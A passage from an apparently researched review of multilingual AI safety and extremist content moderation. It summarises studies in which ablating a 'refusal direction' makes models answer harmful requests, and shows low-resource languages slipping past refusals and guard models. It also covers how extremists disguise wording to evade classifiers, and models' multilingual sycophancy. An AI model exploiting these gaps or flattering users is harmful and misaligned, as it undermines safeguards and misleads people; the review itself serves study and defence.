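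Answers were also less consistent in low-resource languages. Javanese, Bengali and Swahili had more prompts that drew a safe answer on some attempts and an unsafe one on others, and English had the fewest. If a model answers a prompt safely nine times out of ten, a test that runs the prompt once will usually miss the unsafe answer. A model can therefore have a low overall rate of unsafe answers in a language and still be unreliable on many individual prompts.

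### Bad translations and unfamiliar references

Prompt-specific difficulty was most common in the two languages with the least data. In Javanese, τ exceeded the general effect of the language for 44% of the prompts, excluding the 40 reference prompts. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Zhang and colleagues measured this quality with four automatic tools, and native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translations. Both measures were only weakly related to τ.

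MultiJail contains serious mistranslations. Native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming a car. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. A model that answers a mistranslated question has not necessarily done anything unsafe.

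A mistranslation can have a large effect on one prompt but explain little of the variation across thousands of prompt-language pairs. Of the 50 pairs with the most extreme values of τ, six had severe translation errors, compared with about two expected by chance.

The hot-wiring prompt also affects one of the paper's more general findings. Zhang and colleagues report that large values of τ are more concentrated in physical harms such as theft and weapons than in abstract ones such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest values, the average for theft was 4.0, compared with 2.2 for discrimination. But seven of the theft values come from the hot-wiring prompt, one for each of seven languages, and they make up about two thirds of the theft total. Without them, the average for theft would be 2.1, about the same as for discrimination. The average for weapons, 2.7, doesn't depend on this prompt.

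Some prompts had a large τ even though the translation was perfect. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One Bengali prompt asked for an American politician's Social Security number, an identifier that many countries don't have. In other cases, the speakers felt a faithful translation sounded less threatening or less specific than the English. Such mismatches plausibly explain some of the gaps, but 30 examples are too few to measure how common they are.

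The English prompts had problems too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless on their face, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. These prompts make a simple refusal rate harder to interpret, because refusing such a question is a mistake, but they don't explain the values of τ.

### One internal signal for refusal

Studies of models' internal workings may explain why English safety training carries over to other languages at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. For each language, they calculated the step from harmless to harmful prompts using Oppong and colleagues' method. Earlier research on English had found that the direction of this step largely controls whether a model refuses.

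They then removed the part of each internal vector that lies along the English direction while the models were running. This made the models answer far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect, and the models answered nearly 90% or more of the harmful requests in nearly all the languages. Adding a direction instead made refusals more common. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B answered none of the harmful requests in most languages.

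This is stronger evidence than similarity between vectors, because the researchers changed the signal and observed the effect. If a direction computed from German text controls refusals in Korean, the model must be using much the same signal in both languages.

Even without such changes, the models refused at very different rates. The table gives the percentage of 572 harmful prompts that three small open models answered in seven of the languages.

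| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

The amount of available text can't fully explain the differences, because Llama did worse in Japanese and Korean than in Thai, which has less text available. Yoruba is an outlier for all three models.

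A shared refusal direction can still produce different refusal rates if harmful prompts activate it less strongly in some languages. Suppose a model refuses any prompt, in any language, that scores at least 2 along this direction. Harmful English prompts score 3 on average, and most are well above the threshold. If harmful Korean prompts average 2.2, many will score below 2 and the model will answer them.

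The results from Wang and colleagues fit this account fairly well. Harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones. Harmful and harmless prompts were also more clearly separated in English than in the four other languages for which the researchers report a separation score. Among those four, however, the score predicts refusal rates poorly. In Llama, separation was better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet the model answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts formed a tight group, which raises the score even if the group is close to the harmless prompts, so the score is an imperfect test of this account.

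Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the experiment. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and tested a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model answered 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

The results for Belarusian were much like those for the languages in the earlier experiment. Removing the Belarusian direction raised the share of harmful English requests that the model answered to 93%, while removing the Bashkir direction left it almost unchanged at 6%. The Bashkir direction didn't control refusals even in Bashkir, where removing it lowered the share of harmful requests answered from 88% to 72%.

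Adding the English direction reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered in the weakest languages, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. In Belarusian the share fell from 24% to 1%. So part of the refusal mechanism is present in Bashkir and Tajik, but harmful requests in those languages seldom activate it, and activating it artificially prevents only some of the harmful answers.

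A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the signal may also appear at different layers in different languages. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30. The Bashkir signal resembled the English one most closely around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25. Measuring at a single layer could therefore make a language's signal look weaker than it is.

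These results narrow the claim that the refusal direction is universal. The claim seems to hold for languages in which a model already refuses fairly reliably, as the title of the 2025 paper specifies. The results for Bashkir and Tajik agree with those of Oppong and colleagues, who found that little of the English signal carried over to Twi, Hausa and Amharic.

The number of speakers is a poor predictor of which languages will have this problem. Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian but did far worse. Belarusian is close to Russian, and the model may have learned a great deal from Russian. Tajik is close to Persian but uses Cyrillic rather than Arabic script, so the model may benefit less from the resemblance.

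The exact percentages are uncertain because Ivanova tested only one model and used machine-translated prompts, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, even if it was useless. In Belarusian, the model complied with about 24% of harmful prompts, but only 16% of the prompts counted as successful attacks. Some of the answers behind the 92% figure for Tajik may also be useless.

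These results probably differ from the English reversal for at least two reasons, the models tested and the languages used. Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models, and even their lowest-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, have tens of millions of speakers. Wang and colleagues, and Ivanova, tested small open models and got their worst results in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. Grok's low rate of unsafe answers in Bengali is therefore no evidence that it, or any other model, refuses reliably in Tajik.

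Training data seems to matter more than a language's general status. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied a related behaviour, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. The study gave six open models prompts in 38 languages, each with two ready-made replies, one endorsing the user's view and the other disagreeing or refusing. It recorded the reply to which the model assigned the higher probability.

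All six models favoured agreement more often in languages that are almost absent from chatbot training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource ones. The increase ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. But in languages such as Hindi and Tamil, which Shah and colleagues class as low-resource, Sarvam-M did about as well as in high-resource languages. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern.

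The increase was no smaller on dangerous topics. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 18 points on neutral topics and 20 on topics such as illegal activities. This suggests that the models were losing a general ability to disagree in these languages, not just the effects of their safety training. However, the models were choosing between two written replies, not refusing requests, so the percentages don't directly measure refusal rates.

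### Requests for extremist material

Most of these prompts concern harm in general. In MultiJail, 86.9% of answers to prompts about terrorism and organised crime were safe, the second-lowest rate among the 18 categories. The rate was 89.1% for hate speech and offensive language, and 97.8% for requests for private information. These figures are averages over all ten languages, so they don't show whether a Swahili request for terrorist propaganda is more likely to succeed than an English one.

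The general results still suggest that a model with weak refusals in some language is likely to be weak on extremist requests in that language too. Zhang and colleagues found that models that refused one kind of harmful request also tended to refuse the others, as one would expect if a single internal signal controls most refusals. The pattern was much clearer in MultiJail than in XSafety, where it only just passed the researchers' threshold, so there may be exceptions.

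*XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) tests extremist requests specifically. Its 3,840 prompts combine types of content (such as social media posts and articles) with subjects, supposed speakers and purposes. The purposes are propaganda, recruitment, learning tactics and planning attacks. The researchers tested six small open models, then tried two defences on five of them. One was further training on safer answers, and the other was adding safety instructions or examples to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew extremist content.

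| Model | No added defence | After further training | With safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.3 | 74.1 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 82.8 | 67.8 | 44.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 75.0 | 77.2 | 71.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.7 | 94.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | not tested | not tested |

Models of similar size differ greatly. The defences also had unpredictable effects. Safety instructions nearly halved DeepSeek's rate, but both defences made Llama 2 worse. A developer who adds safety training can't assume that refusals have improved without retesting them.

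The researchers also graded answers by severity: 0 for a complete refusal, 1 for ambiguous material, 2 for sympathy for extremist views, 3 for open propaganda, and 4 for recruitment, logistical support or attack planning. They placed the limit of legitimate free expression between levels 2 and 3, but acknowledged that people will disagree about it. Many of Gemma's and DeepSeek's answers were at levels 2 and 3, so some of the extremist content in the table might be lawful speech.

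XGUARD has other weaknesses as evidence about refusals. Abishethvarman and colleagues used Llama 3 to detect extremist content in the answers, apparently including its own, which may have made its score look better than it should. Sorting the answers by purpose was also unreliable, with 28% to 51% classified correctly, depending on the model. The models are now old. XGUARD shows that small open models can differ greatly in how often they refuse extremist requests, but because its results don't compare languages, it can't show how those differences change in Hausa or Urdu.

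### What developers publish about their own models

AI developers test refusals before releasing a model and publish some of the results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The tests exclude the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products, so they mostly measure the model's own behaviour.

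The instructions that Anthropic supplies in its Claude.ai chatbot made Sonnet 5 safer but also more likely to refuse legitimate requests. Compared with having no product instructions, they raised the share of harmful requests that got harmless responses from 96.65% to 99.20%, and the share of legitimate requests wrongly refused from 0.59% to 1.54%.

The card gives only one harmless rate, 96.65%, for all seven languages combined. If each language had the same number of prompts, six languages could have a rate of 98% and the seventh only about 89%. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports "minimal differences" between the same seven languages. That is reassuring about those languages, but the summary doesn't give their individual rates.

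Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 did well on violent extremism prompts about radicalisation, material support and the legitimisation of violence. On a small number of prompts, however, it was more willing than its predecessor to write persuasive text in the voice of a requested character instead of explaining the topic analytically. The Claude.ai instructions reduced this problem. Anthropic doesn't report which languages it occurred in.

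Sonnet 5 is no longer the newest Sonnet model. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) summarises safety tests for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in September and October, but the summaries do not include refusal rates by language.

The Sonnet 5 tests cover seven languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa. They omit Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Yoruba, as well as Bengali, Urdu, Javanese, Thai, Vietnamese, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Zhang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Ivanova each reported which languages had the highest rates of unsafe or non-refusing answers. Of those languages, the tests cover English and Korean but none of the low-resource ones.

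## How extremist vocabulary changes and how its users adapt to moderation

The weaknesses described so far would exist even if nobody tried to exploit them, but some extremists do word their posts to avoid detection by software. Much of their vocabulary changes for other reasons, such as showing who belongs to the group. When a safety classifier improves, the people trying to avoid it will respond, but those joking among themselves may never notice.

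### Kinds of coded expression

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani et al., 2026) sorts coded language into 11 classes and 33 finer mechanisms, according to how a writer hides a meaning and how a reader recovers it. The classes don't depend on the writer's purpose or topic, so one class can contain both a neo-Nazi code and a teenager's word for cannabis.

Two annotators labelled 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky and found coded language in 44.8% of them. The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 to identify the coded posts, with and without a description of the classes in its prompt. The table gives the percentage recall for each class.

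| Class | How it hides the meaning | Recall without description | Recall with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | Changed, separated or masked letters | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Sound substitution | A similar-sounding word | 64.7 | 76.4 |
| Shortening | Initials or clipped words | 59.2 | 72.1 |
| Ciphers | A fixed rule, such as numbers for letters | 58.7 | 95.2 |
| Reassigned words and numbers | A coded meaning that users have agreed on | 56.2 | 71.1 |
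| Word-building | Blended words, prefixes and suffixes | 51.8 | 82.1 |
| Aliases | A nickname for a person or organisation | 62.1 | 100.0 |
| Circumlocution | Euphemism or vague description | 65.2 | 76.3 |
| Metaphor and metonymy | Something similar to or associated with the subject | 73.3 | 93.3 |
| Emoji and symbols | A picture | 83.3 | 93.1 |
| Other languages and scripts | Translation or a different alphabet | 40.0 | 80.0 |

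When given the description, the model found nearly all the ciphers and altered spellings. It did worst on ordinary words and numbers with reassigned meanings, such as the invented slur "pigeons". The last row covers only ten posts because the researchers collected posts in English, so the table provides little evidence about writers who switch languages.

These class scores may overstate the new taxonomy's benefit, since the classes come from that taxonomy. Across all coded posts, the description raised recall from 60.3% to 77.2%, while precision fell from 87.9% to 86.3%. On 800 Chinese restaurant and business reviews labelled by another team, the description also raised macro-F1 over coded and ordinary reviews, from 0.50 to 0.67 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.71 to 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In both languages the task was to find coded language of any kind, most of it unrelated to extremism, so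 none of these scores measures how well a model detects harm.

Extremists use several of the same mechanisms. *Coded Hate*, a guide from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that monitors antisemitism, documents the use of a juice-box emoji to mean "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. The number 271K refers to a false claim about how many Jews died in the Holocaust. "Happy Hedgehog" has the same initials as "Heil Hitler".

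As an antisemitic symbol, the fire-extinguisher emoji alludes to an incident in late 2023, when the Polish politician Grzegorz Braun used an extinguisher to put out Hanukkah candles in parliament. Readers can't infer this meaning from the emoji without knowing about the incident, and a classifier whose training data ends before then can't have learned the association.

Writers can also combine mechanisms. Firoozfar and colleagues found that 257 of the 1,737 coded expressions in their data used more than one. A new code may therefore combine familiar methods, which a detector can look for even if nobody has listed the code yet.

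### Four terms on the way from 4chan to the mainstream

Some coded terms never leave the forum where they started, while others spread as far as videos about healthy eating. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026), a study for the extremism research non-profit Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), follows four terms that have spread to different extents. Benzoni uses "lexical laundering" to mean that a fringe term enters mainstream speech while keeping its extreme meaning for insiders.

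ISD searched more than 15 platforms and forums between September 2025 and March 2026, including 4chan, X, YouTube, Reddit and Telegram. It used about 1,000 keywords, ranging from slurs to coded phrases. Only 30–50% of the matches were relevant, so a language model classified every post using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism. The model classified roughly 305,000 posts as antisemitic, and these make up the final dataset. This implies that the search returned about 600,000 to a million posts.

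About a quarter of the dataset came from 4chan, an anonymous, lightly moderated forum. ISD kept only 20% of the 4chan posts it collected, and Benzoni estimates that the forum's real share was closer to 60%. 4chan also accounted for 51% of the 47,119 posts in which users directed antisemitic abuse at each other, or about 84% after the same correction.

The term that spread least of the four is a homophobic slur that 4chan users attach to other words to make antisemitic insults. Nearly three quarters of its antisemitic uses were on 4chan. Just over 1,000 were on Gab, 8kun and Telegram combined, which also host many extremists, and Benzoni found no real adoption elsewhere.

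"Gorillion" is an invented number used to mock the six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Its use on forums was flat for years. In October 2023, as the war in Gaza began, its use rose sharply on X but hardly changed on 4chan. The war gave people on the larger platform a reason to use a word that already existed.

The term "goyslop" comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites spread unhealthy food to weaken non-Jews, for whom the Hebrew and Yiddish word is *goy*. Through 2023 it appeared almost only on forums. In late 2025 it surged on X and, to a lesser extent, on other platforms, helped by health and wellness creators. One creator used it in 37 videos in six months, and one of that creator's posts drew 205,000 engagements. Some people now use it for any processed food, or for reality television and gambling apps. A candidate for governor of Florida used it to describe school meals,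 then claimed not to know what it meant, and later said he had used it because it was funny.

The suffix "-maxxing" has spread furthest into general use. It comes from the forums of incels, a misogynist subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships, and it now means optimising almost anything. The suffix was never antisemitic in itself, but because it is widely known, extremists can attach it to new words to produce antisemitic terms that sound like ordinary internet slang.

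Benzoni attributes the difference to deniability. Someone who says "goyslop" on a mainstream platform can claim to be talking about crisps, and often is, while the homophobic compound has no plausible harmless meaning. People who would never repeat a slur can therefore spread "goyslop", and each harmless use makes the next hateful one easier to excuse.

This is plausible, but moderation could produce some of the same pattern. If platforms such as YouTube remove overt slurs quickly, researchers will find few of them even when users keep posting them. ISD's access to data also varied greatly between platforms. Benzoni picked the four terms to illustrate stages of a process, so they can't show how often deniable terms succeed. He notes that most new terms on 4chan die out.

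### Whether AI systems miss laundered terms

Benzoni concludes that blocklists can't keep up with new terms and that AI systems miss them too. He refers particularly to moderation based on embeddings, the vectors that represent a text's meaning. A post about "goyslop" in school canteens has a vector close to those of other posts about food, so a system that flags text similar to known hate speech may miss it.

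However, he doesn't report testing any platform's moderation system, and ISD's own classifier is evidence against the broadest version of the claim. It had an F1 of 0.87 when checked against human coding. If 30–50% of the coded posts were antisemitic, as among keyword matches generally, flagging every post would have scored only 0.46 to 0.67. So a language model with a clear definition can usually separate antisemitic posts from harmless ones that contain the same keywords.

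The F1 score still doesn't establish whether AI systems miss new terms, because the classifier saw only posts containing at least one keyword from a list that ISD had developed over years. A post whose only hateful word was missing from the list therefore doesn't count as a miss. The score also combines overt slurs with deniable terms, and Benzoni gives no separate score for "goyslop" or "gorillion". Tests of classifiers on words coined after their training address the question more directly.

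When an extremist term has spread so widely that many people use it without knowing its origin, whether a classifier should flag it depends on the platform's rules. A nutrition influencer who calls a frozen pizza "goyslop" may know nothing about the antisemitic conspiracy theory behind the word. Not flagging the post is correct if the rules prohibit hateful intent, but an error if they prohibit antisemitic vocabulary regardless of intent. Someone has to decide which rule applies before better AI can resolve such cases.

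### Evasion, signalling and slang

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) points out that people who use algospeak want a large audience. Many extremist codes serve a different purpose and would exist even without moderation. For example, 4chan users constantly coin antisemitic terms, though they hardly need to hide antisemitism on that site.

People can use codes to show that they belong to a group. In VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe describe the comments under one TikTok video about Elon Musk's speech at President Trump's 2025 inauguration. Some commenters used emojis, numbers and symbols with neo-Nazi or white supremacist meanings, and some explained to others how to use them correctly. Codes taught in a public comment section aren't very secret, but they let newcomers show that they have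 joined. ADL also notes that some coded content is meant to reinforce antisemitism among people who are already antisemitic.

A term that marks its users as insiders loses that value when everyone uses it. Benzoni quotes an X user complaining that "goyslop" had spread so widely among ordinary people that it had lost its original meaning. Insiders may drop a term because it has become popular, even if no platform has removed it.

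Some people who deliberately evade moderation are not extremists. Hosny and Nasef (2025), in *Lexical algorithmic resistance*, study Arab Facebook users who altered words to get pro-Palestinian posts past the platform's moderation. The practice became noticeable in May 2021, during the evictions in the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, and grew during the war that began in October 2023. A classifier that treated altered Arabic spelling as a sign of terrorism would flag many of these users.

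It is seldom possible to tell from the text alone whether someone chose a phrase to evade moderation. Behaviour is better evidence, for example when a group sends its followers a list of substitutes for words that platforms remove. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) lists phrases that extremists use, but for most of them it advises against inferring anything without a clear extremist connection. "Every single time" is antisemitic shorthand in some comments, but in most sentences it has its ordinary meaning.

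### What disguise costs in readers

Someone who does want to evade moderation faces a problem, because wording that confuses a classifier may also confuse people. Fillies and colleagues put this into a formula. Let d be the amount of disguise, such as the number of words replaced, U(d) the share of readers who still understand the message, and D(d) the probability that a detector flags it. The writer gains most from the level of disguise that maximises:

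U(d) × (1 − D(d))

Suppose 90% of readers understand a lightly disguised message, but the detector catches 80% of such messages. On average, 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, of the intended readers receive and understand the message. With moderate disguise, 70% understand and the detector catches 40%, so the share is 42%. With heavy disguise, 20% understand and the detector catches 10%, so the share is 18%. In this invented example, moderate disguise reaches the most people who understand the message.

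The researchers define a text's "individual majority understandable modulation" as the smallest amount of disguise at which most readers no longer understand it. The "majority understandable modulation" is the average over many texts. Disguising a text beyond that point still lowers detection, but most of its audience can no longer understand the message.

To estimate these points, they wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 in English and disguised each in seven ways at five levels, changing the most telling words first. Seven language models then judged whether the resulting 700 texts contained misinformation. In a separate task, which measured understanding, the models tried to restore the original words.

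When the researchers replaced words with unrelated code words, GPT-4o-mini's understanding fell below half after an average of 0.85 replacements, and its detection fell below half after 2.7 (another table in the paper gives 3.7). In all seven models, understanding fell below half first, after 0.5 to 1.2 replacements, compared with 1.7 to 3.7 for detection. The models could evidently flag a statement without understanding every word, perhaps because the rest of the sentence contained enough clues.

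The curves the researchers fitted to GPT-4o-mini's results imply that U(d) × (1 − D(d)) never exceeds about 4%, so unfamiliar code words would be a very poor way to reach strangers.

Altered spelling had almost the opposite effect. With five words changed into misspellings that aren't real words, GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of the statements and could restore most of the words. Substituting numbers and symbols for letters is so common that language models have learned the usual substitutions. A message disguised this way stays readable to people but also to these models, though word lists and older classifiers may still miss it.

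The detection results are more convincing than the understanding results. The study tested understanding without human participants, and its test required restoring the exact original word. That test is probably too strict and underestimates how well people understand paraphrases, since a reader can understand "passed away" without guessing that the writer first wrote "died". In the detection task, heavily disguised claims may contain no recognisable misinformation to detect, because code words have replaced most of the claim. The study covers only one topic and one language, so its results may not carry over to hate speech or terrorist propaganda.

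Fillies and colleagues' experiment applies to readers who are seeing a code for the first time, but extremist groups can teach a code to their followers. *Exploit and Evade to Remain and Expand* (Ayad, 2023) reports that Islamic State supporters posing as news outlets developed a code of 42 emojis and distributed a key to it. The list had grown to 47 by early 2026, according to *Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026). A key makes heavily disguised messages readable, but only to people who have it, and researchers and moderators can obtain it too.

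Laundered terms avoid much of this trade-off. A reader who doesn't know the conspiracy theory behind "goyslop" still understands a post about bad food, while insiders also recognize the reference. This may be why such terms spread so much further than emoji ciphers.

### When changing a text is worth the trouble

Strategic classification, a model that Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, describes how people respond to a classifier that makes decisions about them. The system chooses a classifier first, and each user then decides whether to change what the classifier sees. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) writes the user's choice as:

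Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [h(x′) − c(x, x′)]

Here x is the original text and x′ a possible replacement. The classifier's decision h(x′) is 1 if the replacement passes and −1 if the platform blocks it, and c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. "Argmax" means the version that makes the expression in brackets largest. The paper's example is a loan applicant, but the same reasoning applies to posts.

A user gains 2 if a text passes instead of being blocked, the difference between 1 and −1. A user whose text would be blocked will therefore change it if some version that passes involves a loss of less than 2. Suppose each replaced word involves a loss of 0.6, counting both effort and lost readers. If three replacements are enough, the loss is 1.8 and the user makes them. If the platform improves its classifier so that four are necessary, the loss rises to 2.4 and the user doesn't make them. A classifier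 can therefore deter evasion without being impossible to fool, as long as users would lose more than they gain by fooling it.

Stricter classifiers also make things harder for people who have done nothing wrong. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term "individual burden" for the effort that people who deserve to pass must make to get the right decision. A journalist who quotes an extremist slogan, for example, might have to reword the article to keep it online. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) applies the model to social media and finds that moderation can encourage users near the boundary to follow a platform's guidelines, but can also filter out legitimate expression.

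In the basic model, users know exactly how the classifier works, but extremists usually don't. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), users have to estimate the classifier from the decisions they can observe, and in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), they are unsure which classifier they will face. Both are closer to conditions on a platform, where supporters learn partly by seeing which posts stay up. If they guess wrong, they may disguise a post that would have passed anyway or disguise one too little to pass.

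Language also differs from a loan application in that a disguise can confuse fewer readers over time. A new code may baffle most readers when it first appears but hardly any by the hundredth post. A code that too few readers understood in January could therefore be worth using by June, even if the classifier hasn't changed. Fillies and colleagues similarly argue that communities with more shared knowledge can tolerate more disguise.

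Users can also respond to blocking by opening new accounts instead of changing their wording. Ayad quotes an Islamic State video that tells supporters, "If they close one account, open another three." The easier it is to open a new account, the less a supporter loses when the platform removes a post, and the less reason they have to disguise their wording.

### Islamic State accounts in Bengali, Kurdish and Arabic

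The model predicts that nobody will disguise their wording if plain wording gets through. Observations of Islamic State supporters fit this prediction fairly well. For *Coordinating Through Chaos*, ISD analysts examined 500 accounts, channels and websites in December 2025 and January 2026. They found pro-Islamic State accounts on Facebook with simple keyword searches, which would hardly have worked if all the supporters had been disguising their vocabulary.

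Bengali-language accounts had the highest engagement on unaltered Islamic State videos on Facebook. One profile with more than 13,000 followers drew 359,000 views in a month from eight clips of official videos. Ayad says that Bengali-language supporters appeared to face less moderation than others. On TikTok, analysts found four linked accounts that shared Islamic State material in Kurdish, and Ayad says they stayed online because of the language they used.

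Platforms may also moderate the group's supporters less strictly in Arabic than in English. *AI-powered Translation* (Bolpagni, 2025) reports, based on direct monitoring, that platforms are less likely to remove the group's propaganda in Arabic. It attributes this partly to a shortage of Arabic-speaking moderators and of training data for Arabic dialects.

Neither Ayad nor Bolpagni gives removal rates by language. High view counts in Bengali could partly reflect how many people speak the language. Much of the material was also video, so it may have stayed online because of gaps in video matching and human review more than in text classifiers. Still, both accounts, like the tests of guard models, suggest that protection is weaker outside English.

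Supporters disguise their wording where they expect moderation. Ayad says that influencers and groups still post "broken text", a simple way of altering written words, and he recommends that platforms improve their automated tools to recognise it. Language models read altered spelling easily in Fillies and colleagues' experiment, so the continued use of broken text suggests that platforms are using weaker systems for at least some of these posts, or that the results for English don't hold in other languages.

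*Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes social media users who evade classifiers by leaving out the dots that distinguish many Arabic letters. A practised reader can often infer the missing dots from context, but the words are unfamiliar to a model. The paper proposes several ways for existing Arabic models to handle such text without additional training. Developers can therefore sometimes reverse an altered spelling before classification, which takes less work than collecting new examples.

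People also use a low-resource language to hide hate speech in a larger one. ISD's *Hidden hate* (2025) documents 134 TikTok comments from 2024 in which users combined Amharic with hateful or insulting text in ten European languages, or translated the text into Amharic. Of the 18 translations, 17 clearly incited violence. Analysts reported 16 of the worst comments to TikTok, which acted on five. It expressly declined to remove six, of which five called for genocide and four were in English.

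These figures show that weak coverage of Amharic can affect people who don't speak it. A platform that treats Amharic moderation as a service only for Ethiopian users may leave a gap in its English moderation. The figures don't give a general failure rate, because ISD found the comments by chance and chose which ones to report.

### Extremists' use of AI for translation and wording

Extremist organisations have encouraged their supporters to use AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that an English-language magazine of ISIS-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region, advised readers to use chatbots for research and propaganda without revealing sensitive information. Fortune (2025) reports that US lawmakers were told the Islamic State and al-Qaida had run workshops to teach supporters to use AI.

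Translation is one of the best-documented extremist uses of AI. Bolpagni describes a video that a user posted in May 2025 on a server run by Islamic State supporters, with more than 10,800 users. The video was an Arabic reading of an editorial from the group's weekly newsletter, al-Naba. Its producer had used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to transcribe the audio and translate it into English for subtitles. Another supporter praised the translation and welcomed the use of AI tools.

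Refusals are little help in a case like this because Whisper, which converts speech into text, isn't trained to refuse requests. It's also freely available, so people can run it on their own computers without a guard model. However, Whisper works less well in less common languages and translates only into English, where moderation is usually strongest. It couldn't by itself have translated the editorial into Hausa or Bengali, though general-purpose language models can translate between many more pairs of languages.

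Machine translation could make propaganda easier to detect in some languages. Guard models are often trained on machine-translated examples, so a translated editorial in fairly standard Arabic may resemble their training data more closely than a supporter's own slang does. Nobody appears to have tested this on terrorist material, and any benefit would be small in languages that a guard model handles very poorly.

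AI can also help extremists word their content. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, argue that AI-generated extremist content often falls below platforms' thresholds, because many of these focus on obvious names and slogans or explicit harms such as attack planning. A fluent essay that promotes an extremist worldview without naming a group may contain nothing these rules cover. They also note that jihadists, the extreme right and violent misogynists use AI differently, so a single test category for "violent extremist content" may miss important differences.

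This is a different problem from coded vocabulary, because readers can fully understand an essay that avoids slogans without learning a code. None of these accounts describes extremists using a chatbot to invent coded terms, although they would probably find it easy to try.

Most extremist use of AI seems fairly modest so far. Most of the documented Islamic State cases involve supporters rather than official accounts, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, finds that extremists mainly use AI for translation, propaganda and, most recently, planning attacks, and that they are much less sophisticated than cybercriminals. But he sees them becoming more organised. Islamic State supporters have asked each other for advice on "dark" language models, and members of other movements share prompts and split the cost of chatbot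 subscriptions.

Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, conclude that AI makes the worst possible outcomes more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as propaganda. Islamic State supporters' earlier translation work supports this conclusion. In 2023, Ayad counted more than 60 support groups working in more than 23 languages. AI lets a single supporter do some of that work faster, and in languages where those groups had no translators.

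## What time and new words do to a trained classifier

Without updates, a classifier has no data on words coined after its training, and it tends to treat older words as harmless even if they have since become insults. It can also make the opposite error, for instance by treating a slur as hateful when it is used by a group that has reclaimed it.

Words that gain a hateful meaning often keep their old one. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled 19 English examples, including "snowflake", "ratchet" and "pansy", by comparing American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024. They chose only words that still have a harmless sense, so the list can't show how often words keep one.

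Measured drops in a classifier's performance over time vary a lot, partly because one year's posts can be harder to classify than another's, regardless of the model's age.

### Testing on posts from another period

Researchers usually split a labelled dataset at random, training on perhaps 80% of the posts and testing on the rest. The training and test posts then come from the same months and mention the same events, people and slang. In a chronological split, researchers train on earlier posts and test on later ones, which is closer to what happens after a company deploys a classifier.

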